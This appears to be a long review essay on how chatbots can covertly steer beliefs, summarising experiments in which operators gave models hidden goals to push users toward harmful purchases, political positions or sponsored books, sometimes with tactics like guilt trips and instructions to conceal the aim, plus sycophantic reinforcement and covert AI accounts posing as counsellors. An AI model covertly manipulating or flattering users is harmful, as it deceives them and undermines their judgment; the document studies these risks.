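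Fact-checking could reduce users' trust in the system. In the model, a user's private measurements eventually disagree sharply with the belief they act on, but the user never notices this or concludes that the system is unreliable. Real people sometimes do. Brooks gave up his belief after a different company's chatbot, Google's Gemini, responded sceptically to his theory. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that changes over time, but only if it changes slowly and stays high enough to keep the feedback loop going. The theorem doesn't cover a population that loses trust in the system after discovering that it was wrong, so how strongly it applies to real life depends on how often people lose trust this way.

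The alternative is to keep track of where each report came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to do this. The models had to judge the answer to a yes-or-no question from a series of reports. Some reports contained a new observation and others only repeated an earlier one, and the prompt labelled which was which. The training penalised a model for changing its judgment after a repeated observation, and for changing it too much or too little after a new one.

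Before this extra training, the models were bad at telling the two apart. After eight relayed reports that added no evidence, their judgments had drifted enough to move an undecided person to about 73% or 75% confidence. With the extra training, the drift was 89% to 91% smaller, enough to move the same person to only 52% or 53%. The models still responded to new observations about as well as before, so the training hadn't simply made them less responsive to all information.

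Huang and colleagues then simulated a feedback loop. The more confident the model was, the more often simulated people repeated its claims, and those repetitions went back into the model's input. Over three rounds, the extra training again substantially reduced the drift in both models. In the terms of the lock-in hypothesis, the models had learned not to treat repetitions of their own claims as new evidence.

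They could do so because the prompt labelled every copy. Huang and colleagues treat tracing where a report came from as a separate problem, and it is probably the harder one. Web pages seldom record whether a writer got a claim from a chatbot, and a chatbot's answer doesn't show how many of the opinions behind it originated in chatbot answers given to other people.

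## The case that the main danger is an operator with an agenda

A flattering chatbot pushes people toward whatever they already think, so its users end up mistaken in different directions. An operator who wants everyone to reach the same conclusion can do more damage, at least in the vaccine model. In this version, the chatbot must still choose between two true facts, but it reports one that makes vaccines look dangerous whenever it can, regardless of what the user has said. It has such a fact to report in 64% of rounds. A naive user drifts toward the falsehood from any starting point, and an undecided one reaches 99% confidence in it after about 43 replies on average. The same undecided user would have about a 15% chance of ever reaching that level of confidence with the chatbot that always flattered.

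The figures for the slanted chatbot were newly calculated from the parameters that Chandra and colleagues used. The operator's power in this model depends on hiding the slant, since a user who knew about it could correct for it.

### What an operator can change

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform on which they could change the instructions, the suggested questions and how the system looked up information. Companies control the same features in products such as ChatGPT, and can also train the model further and store information about each user.

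| Lever | What the operator does | What changes in the user's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Edits the text the chatbot receives before each conversation | Which facts and arguments it brings up, and how it words them |
| Further training | Rewards answers that serve the operator's aim | The same, but without a written instruction that somebody could leak |
| Retrieved sources | Chooses or ranks the pages the chatbot can search | Which reports reach the user, even if every citation is genuine |
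| Suggested questions | Puts topics or news stories on the home screen | What the user asks about in the first place |
| Memory of the user | Stores what the user has said or what the system has inferred | Which facts and explanations this particular user gets |

Suggested questions may steer a conversation even though users can ignore them. In a field experiment, Velez and colleagues wanted the chatbot to bring up universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone), but the subject rarely fitted the conversation. After the researchers added an economics news story and some conversation starters about money, more users encountered the topic.

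An operator can use an AI system's memory to treat users differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a test in which scripted users, identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, revealed that identity to an AI system and then asked it the same question. The systems adapted their answers to the user on a trivial question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Grok also did so on gun control, a contentious topic on which the user had revealed no view. Claude refused to answer most users but engaged more with conservatives, without adopting their position. Some of these patterns changed between versions of a system.

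The audit shows that two people can ask the same question and get different evidence, much like the broker's two clients, though it doesn't show that any company planned this. A system with memory could carry what it learned about someone's politics into every later conversation.

People already try to use some of these levers for political ends. The edits to Grok's instructions are one example. Political campaigns and covert influence operations also use AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to reports cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can also try to influence a chatbot's sources. Velez and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from July 2026 on politicians trying to change what chatbots say about them. These reports are evidence of attempts, but they don't establish how many people changed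 their minds.

### Experiments with hidden incentives

Researchers have given chatbots concealed goals and measured the effect on people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three imaginary decisions each. Some made financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but expensive subscription fees.

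Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, then rated them again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and came in three versions. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user toward a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

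| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful financial switches, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the hidden goal, but the gap is wide in both sets of figures.

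The list of tactics made little difference to these choices, so Sabour and colleagues conclude that an operator needs no special expertise. That seems right up to a point, but even the version without the list was given the user's personality traits and told to consider the user's vulnerabilities before each reply. The products were also fictional and had no brand names, so participants had little information beyond a short description and the chatbot's advice, whereas someone spending their own money could look up reviews.

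*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports a larger experiment that measured beliefs directly. Its 1,035 participants each picked an everyday question about, for example, money, health or relationships. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. In some groups the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent on it or steering them toward sponsored products. In others the incentive was prosocial, such as encouraging the user to seek support from friends, and in two groups the chatbot was neutral. In half of the groups, the chatbot knew the participant's background, personality and values.

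| Hidden incentive | Average shift, personalised | Average shift, generic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +10.4 points | +9.7 points |
| Prosocial | −0.4 points | −2.8 points |
| None | −0.5 points | +3.5 points |

For the groups with an incentive, a positive number means a shift in the direction the chatbot was pushing. These comparisons come from the first version of the paper, which also reports an average shift of 5.8 points across all four groups with an incentive, compared with 1.4 for the neutral groups. It concludes that hidden incentives reliably steer beliefs in the intended direction. But the four figures in the table average only about 4.2 points. The higher average appears to come from counting the prosocial groups' movement away from their incentive as movement toward it. The clear result is a shift of about ten points under harmful incentives.

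The researchers suggest that people had less room to move on the prosocial statements because they already agreed with many of them, so the result doesn't mean that harmful aims are easier to promote.

Personalisation made no significant difference with either kind of incentive, although the chatbot did use the information. Human raters scored a small sample of the personalised conversations at 3.8 out of 5 for tailoring, compared with 2.0 for the generic ones. The researchers think current models may already respond well enough to what a person says that a profile adds little.

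They also tested whether language models could predict how far each participant's belief would move. Four models read the conversation and the first rating, then guessed the second. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46, and adding personal details didn't consistently improve it. But the predictions missed by 14 to 17 points on average, about as much as always guessing "no change" would have, since participants' beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other.

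Neither experiment followed participants up later, so both are evidence of steering and not of lock-in.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

An operator would also want to know which methods of persuasion work best. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a percentage scale, then talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final views with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

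| Change to the system | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 points |
| A reward model to choose replies, with open models | 2.3 points |
| A reward model to choose replies, with commercial models | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
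| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed mainly in the further training OpenAI gave them. That training apparently mattered more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed.

The reward model is the clearest example of how an operator can learn from its users. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations, using data on how much each person's opinion had moved. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot if it had suitable conversations to train on. Training models only to imitate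 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

With most of the successful changes, the chatbot made more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and 75% among models that their own developers had trained further.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment. The combination that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

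The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models that make many claims may just make more mistakes. This is convenient for an operator, because it suggests that telling a model to lie doesn't make it more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later compared AI systems with human persuaders. AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before sending each one, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37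 per conversation to 12, which supports the idea that its advantage lies in the volume of information.

Participants were also poor at judging the accuracy of that information. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the accuracy of AI persuasion therefore depends mainly on the people who build and run the system.

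A chatbot that is good at changing attitudes is not necessarily good at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that asked people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight instructions tested, the one to supply information was the worst at getting signatures, though it was among the best at changing attitudes. Across conditions, effects on attitudes and on signing were not significantly correlated. The chatbots mostly got signatures from people who already supported the cause. An operator could therefore influence a political outcome without changing anyone's beliefs, but for the same reason the petition results are weak evidence about steering beliefs.

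### One change, many users

A human propagandist has to recruit and pay people to deliver a message. The operator of a popular chatbot can edit one set of instructions, and every user's next conversation will follow them. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update spread this way, although the company had no agenda in that case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that equal access to the technology wouldn't solve the problem. If rival campaigns use the same AI system, its supplier can still decide which positions it will argue for.

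The operator can also see how people respond. A television station doesn't know which viewers changed their minds, but a company can give different users different versions of a chatbot and keep the one that shifts their beliefs most. If belief shifts vary as much between people as they did in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, about 7,600 users per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. A company with millions of users could run many such tests at once, and the differences between versions could be too small for any one user to notice.

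That calculation assumes the operator can measure beliefs. Researchers ask people to rate a statement before and after, but a company that did this in ordinary use would reveal what it was doing. It would have to infer beliefs from the conversations, and the models in *The Hidden Puppet Master* did that badly for individuals. Random errors would partly average out over thousands of users, but a consistent error could lead the operator to pick the wrong version. Commercial operators have an easier task because they can count sales. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22.4% to 61.1% depending on the condition, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

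### A forecast of rival advisers

If there are several operators, each might hold on to its own group of users. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), an essay labelled speculative fiction, describes how this could happen. In the story, by 2028 people on the political right, on the far left and in the middle use different AI advisers. Another adviser is more accurate than any of these, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and a rival has become very good at making its own users distrust the accurate one.

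People then have their advisers bet against each other, which should expose the bad ones. At first the accurate adviser wins. Over time, all the advisers come to agree on precise facts that people can soon check, while the less accurate ones develop worldviews that are hard to test or in which losing a bet doesn't matter. The advisers compete for people who haven't yet committed, because they are easier to win over, until most people rely permanently on one adviser.

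This would count as lock-in by both the resistance and exposure tests. Users would distrust outside sources, as in Nguyen's echo chambers, and would meet contrary evidence only through an adviser that explained it away. Some of the steps are plausible, since people in the persuasion experiments were bad at spotting inaccurate claims, and a well-fitting explanation can protect a belief from rival ones. But no experiment has shown that people become permanently attached to an AI adviser, and Gooen gives no probability that they will. The people in the story also choose advisers whose politics they know, so the danger doesn't depend on a concealed agenda.

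### Conversations that researchers arranged

Critics of this view point out that almost all the evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to talk with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues argue that such experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation has begun. In everyday use, few people raise any given political topic, and a chatbot that keeps raising it risks being caught. Hackenburg and colleagues said of their own 2025 results that it was unclear whether people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey.

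This is a serious problem for claims about elections. It matters less for purchases and personal advice, because someone who asks a chatbot which fitness tracker to buy has already started the conversation that a commercial operator wants. Paid experiments could underestimate the danger in some respects, because participants usually talk once to a chatbot they don't know, whereas real users may come back for months to one they trust.

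The field experiment by Velez and colleagues addressed both problems by giving people a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks over several weeks. However, its covert treatment changed only the chatbot's instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that further training or biased sources might have had a larger effect.

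## The case that covert steering is weak in everyday use

An operator who edits a chatbot's instructions still has to wait for a relevant conversation. Most people use chatbots for tasks such as planning a trip or drafting an email, where a remark about welfare policy would look as odd as Grok's remarks about South Africa did in reply to a question about baseball. The main evidence that this limits covert steering is a field experiment by Velez and colleagues that ran for about three months.

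### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026, the researchers invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email to try a new general-purpose chatbot. It could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, and people could import their preferences from an AI system they already used. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, earning small payments for tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks and paid everyone for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

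- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a concealed instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without that instruction.
- 632 people also used the unmodified chatbot, but at the end they had a single conversation with a chatbot that set out to change their view of basic income.

The chatbot's hidden instruction was to explain basic income when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add a sentence or two for or against it. The chatbot was to do this at most once per conversation, and not to bring up basic income if no opening arose.

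Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the steering a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it connects easily to everyday talk about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive for promoting it as a response to job losses that AI might cause.

At the end of the eight weeks, participants rated three statements about basic income on five-point scales. People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction had moved about 0.05 points toward the side the chatbot argued, or 0.034 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely opinions spread). The single open conversation moved people by about half a point, or 0.36 SD. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a "yes" vote in a hypothetical ballot. The hidden instruction shifted that vote by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

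The smaller effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD. It counts as statistically significant (p = .025) because the researchers had registered a one-sided test in advance, which looks only for movement in the intended direction. A two-sided test would put it right at the usual cut-off of .05. The one-point shift in the imaginary ballot was not significant, and the researchers found no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment, nor any sign that one was building up. Even the top of the interval, 0.069 SD, is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

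### Why the effect was so small

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations in the first group, and 40% of the people in that group never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to see one. After five weeks only a third had, so they added the economics news story and the conversation starters. They estimate that reaching as many people without those additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

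The chatbot did not always argue its assigned side when basic income came up. Only 44% of the group had had a conversation in which it clearly did so by the time the final survey opened. When it was supposed to argue against basic income, it often began by conceding the benefits.

The average effect of 0.034 SD includes people who never heard the assigned argument, so it understates the effect on those who did. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives the rough effect on those additional people, which Velez and colleagues put at 0.068 SD, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.136. This estimate assumes that the instruction did nothing to people who never heard the argument, which seems reasonable.

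Basic income rarely came up, but that explains only part of the result. One open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden instruction, and about five times after correcting for people who heard nothing about basic income. The remaining difference must come from what happened when the subject did come up.

Covert steering was weak partly because the chatbot said very little about basic income. Conversational AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, but the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot steered openly. The models were able to persuade people in a test before the launch, where a single conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with the platform's default model, DeepSeek V3.2, and by 0.82 SD with its advanced one, Claude Sonnet 5. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks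 Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found Claude models the most persuasive in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while a participant in the first group might have read two sentences about basic income a month before the survey. About a quarter of those who took the survey had had a suitable opening within the previous 24 hours. Among them, the estimated effect on people who read the argument was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people weren't a random subset, so the comparison is tentative. If it is right, the tenfold gap is partly due to people quickly forgetting a passing remark, and it overstates how much weaker a hidden argument is when someone reads it.

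Velez and colleagues also report that more exposure didn't produce more persuasion. They replayed each participant's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction switched on to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would offer. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's views shifted no more than the second's.

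This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, according to a rough new calculation from the published averages. The experiment wasn't precise enough to distinguish a difference that small from zero. It rules out a big effect from a few extra mentions, but small effects could still add up.

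### When the subject was already under discussion

Another test on the same platform complicates the sceptical reading. In July, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media with one of two randomly assigned versions of the chatbot. One version had a concealed instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account.

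The slanted version used both selection and framing. It was instructed to bring up benefits, leave out harms unless the user mentioned them, and attribute problems to how people use social media. It was also instructed to encourage users to turn on web search, then to search for phrases such as "social media benefits mental health research" and cite the results.

People who talked to the slanted version ended up 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than those who talked to the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 SD.

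| What the chatbot did | When researchers measured opinions | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden arguments about basic income, whole group | After eight weeks | 0.034 |
| The same, people who heard the argument | After eight weeks | 0.068 |
| The same, people who heard the argument and had a recent opening | Within 24 hours of the opening | 0.14 |
| One open conversation about basic income | Immediately | 0.36 |
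| Hidden slant on social media | During the test | 0.168 |
| The same | Three weeks later | 0.101 |
| The same | About nine weeks after the slant ended | 0.03, not significant |

The researchers didn't register this test in advance, and they compared the slanted chatbot with a balanced one that may have moved people the other way. The effect also came mainly from two of the five survey statements, which said that heavy social media use harms young people and that scientists agree social media is harmful. These are fairly specific beliefs, and a chatbot that cites only favourable research could easily weaken them.

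Velez and colleagues see this test as closer to their open conversation than to everyday use, because they told people what to talk about. They are right about the topic, but the chatbot concealed its aim as it did in the main experiment and still had about five times the effect it had there, so concealment alone doesn't make steering weak. The argument about basic income had a weak effect largely because the chatbot had to bring it up in conversations about something else, and an operator whose subject comes up anyway doesn't have that problem.

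### How often politics comes up

How far the result extends depends on what people talk to chatbots about. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Paid experiments guarantee that participants receive the message.

Covert steering on political issues often fails in everyday use because few conversations touch on them. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.04% of conversations included questions about abortion, 0.3% about immigration, 0.7% about the war in Iran and 1.8% about economic problems. Figures from a commercial chatbot look similar. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude during one week in September touched on politics, public policy or social issues.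 About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

A small share of conversations can still reach a large share of people. Basic income came up in one conversation in thirty, but 60% of the participants encountered it at least once. A topic's share of conversations also changes over time. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September figure. Election-related activity peaked at just over 1% in 2024, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*, but that figure covered all the company's products, so the two years aren't directly comparable.

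Most of these users wanted information, such as where a candidate stood, rather than a recommendation. But they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* quotes a *New York Times* report from July on voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out. Someone who does this has raised the subject, probably knows little about the candidates and may vote within days. Their situation is much more like the social media test than the basic income one. The argument that openings for steering are scarce is therefore strongest for big national issues in an ordinary week and weakest for obscure contests just before a vote.

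### Evidence from campaigns

Political scientists also expect small effects because most campaigning has them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two large experiments, estimates that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

Velez and colleagues describe the effect of the hidden instruction as about as large as the effect of campaign advertisements on how people rate a candidate. They call both effects small, but campaigns pay heavily for advertisements, while a chatbot's operator can add an instruction for almost nothing.

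In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. But Simon also cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. On those figures, the difficulty of getting attention reduces AI's cost advantage but doesn't remove it.

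In the 2026 midterms, a few campaigns used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, and one reported that only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Tadepalli also notes that Republican groups bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. The polling error is weak evidence against AI persuasion, because polls miss for many reasons and an advertisement made with AI isn't a conversation. The low reply rate is better evidence, but it concerns unsolicited texts from strangers. The operator of a popular assistant already has its users' attention, and Tadepalli explicitly leaves aside AI systems that control a platform.

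Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion for the research organisation Forethought, giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments. But one of Linch's examples is evidence against this conclusion. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. The accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of human users did. Some used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. Here too, covert persuasion worked on people who had started the discussion themselves.

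### What suspicion costs the operator

An operator could create more opportunities to steer users by raising a subject more often or arguing harder, but users might notice. Even people whose chatbot had the restrained instruction were more likely than users of the unmodified chatbot to say that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each).

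These differences in what people said are small. The two groups trusted the chatbot about equally and sent about the same number of messages, although the weekly payments gave dissatisfied users a reason to stay. It is unknown whether they would have stopped using a free commercial product.

Users would probably like the chatbot's replies even less if it argued harder. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages that had led the chatbot to mention basic income and generated new replies using the instruction from the open conversation. A reward model scored the original, subtler replies 0.41 SD higher. Training a chatbot on user approval would therefore work against a company's attempt to make it argue forcefully.

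Suspicion also makes arguments less effective. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom saw a short warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade and that the information may be selective. The warning cut the change in their attitudes by about 48%. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced the change by 28%.

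The field experiment's consent form mentioned that participants might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more guarded than ordinary users. The form probably had less effect than a warning shown just before a conversation would, and people who had the open conversation had signed it too.

### Beliefs that users raise themselves

The experiment is narrower than its title suggests. It tested one issue and one restrained instruction, and a second AI model deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention of basic income seemed forced. An operator who wanted to push users to the left or right in general would have opportunities to do so in many more conversations. Velez and colleagues reply that such a slant would also appear in more answers, so outside auditors would be more likely to catch it. They expect smaller effects on polarised issues, where people's views are harder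 to change.

A bigger gap is that the chatbot always argued against what people already thought, except with the few who had no view. The experiment therefore didn't test a chatbot that reinforces a belief. Reinforcement avoids both obstacles that made the hidden instruction weak. The user brings up the belief, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for an opening, and the user is inclined to accept what it says. Allan Brooks, for example, kept returning to his supposed mathematical discovery, and each time ChatGPT had another chance to affirm it. Agreement is also less likely to drive users away, since many like it.

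The survey was poorly suited to detecting reinforcement anyway. Someone who already strongly agrees with basic income can't score higher on a five-point scale, but could still become more resistant to arguments against it. Testing for that would require showing people contrary evidence afterwards and measuring how much their views changed.

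## Would users notice?

In the field experiment, people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to say that it felt biased. People who only sense bias aren't well protected, since they don't know which claims to discount. The informed user in the vaccine model could correct the odds because they knew which way the chatbot leaned and could estimate how often. Even someone who sees the slant clearly may believe it had no effect on them.

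### Choosing a sponsored book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured separately whether people noticed a slant and whether they could tell what it favoured. In early 2026, 2,012 regular readers of e-books browsed a catalogue of 5,495 titles and each chose one to receive. The researchers randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They assigned participants to five groups:

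- One group used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top.
- Another used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- In the third group, the chatbot had an instruction to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- The fourth group used the same persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
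- In the fifth, the persuasive chatbot also had an instruction to hide what it was doing.

The chatbots ran on five different models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the results didn't differ significantly between them.

Participants then said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes picked the products they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those picks that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

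| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The low scores in the first two rows are not very alarming, because placing books first had little influence, so there was little to notice. The persuasive chatbot is more worrying because it roughly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but only 22.3% of them reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it concealed its aim. Most people noticed nothing, but those who did usually knew what the chatbot was promoting, since 80% of their picks were correct with the open version and 68% with the concealed one.

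Some people suspect a system of bias whatever it does. The published figures imply that about one person in ten reported bias even when the system only placed sponsored books first, and these people were not much better than chance at identifying which books it had favoured. A shop with a million customers would therefore receive many complaints about a nearly neutral chatbot, so complaints alone wouldn't expose a slanted one.

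The chatbot's method helps explain why so few people caught it. It rarely made outright false claims. It wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it often attached caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it did more of this, although the researchers didn't vary these tactics experimentally. To notice the uneven treatment, a user would have to imagine a warmer description of an unsponsored book.

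Concealment cut the chatbot's effect, measured from the 20% expected by chance, from about 41 percentage points to 21. It cut detection accuracy by nearly the same proportion. An operator who wants secrecy must give up some of the chatbot's influence but can keep much of it.

The warning and labels roughly doubled detection accuracy but lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some people may also have noticed the promotion but not called it bias, because the shop was open about it. If so, 35% understates how many noticed. Readers also can't learn from a label how the chatbot has described the other books.

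At the end, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it, which is understandable because the whole catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites and a sponsored book was as likely to be good as any other. People may look harder for a slant when a bad choice would have worse consequences for them.

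### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Unlike the book experiment, an older experiment asked people whether the AI had changed their minds. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had set to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved people the other way by a similar amount.

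Few participants noticed the slant, especially when the assistant shared their view. When it argued against their view, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% when it agreed with them. This suggests that users may also fail to notice sycophancy, which slants answers toward what they already think.

About 34% of people whose view the assistant shared said that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those whose view it opposed. The second group was therefore less inclined to think the assistant had affected them, although they were better at seeing its slant. The comparison is rough, because a person can feel inspired by a suggestion without changing their mind.

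It is also rough because Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only at the end what they had thought at the beginning. The assistant had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 SD. This may help explain why people don't notice their views changing. If someone's memory of their earlier opinion shifts along with the opinion, they will find little difference when they compare the two.

GPT-3 is now outdated, but later work from the same laboratory found much the same thing. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments, published in March 2026, in which more than 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of its suggestions. Roughly three-quarters of those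 who had help from the AI called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. People remained susceptible even when the researchers added a disclaimer like the one on ChatGPT, which tells users that it can make mistakes.

### Warnings and lessons

Telling users that an AI system makes mistakes may be the wrong kind of warning. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), people sorted images by colour with help from an AI system that gave wrong advice on one type of image. People got 32% of those images wrong if they had been told that the system made errors, and 35% if they had not. Without any AI help, the figure was 4%. The warning seems to have helped more in a later phase, when the error rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

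The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested covered motives as well as mistakes, and it cut attitude change by about half. In their second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue, but this added almost nothing to the effect. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the more specific one by 3.5.

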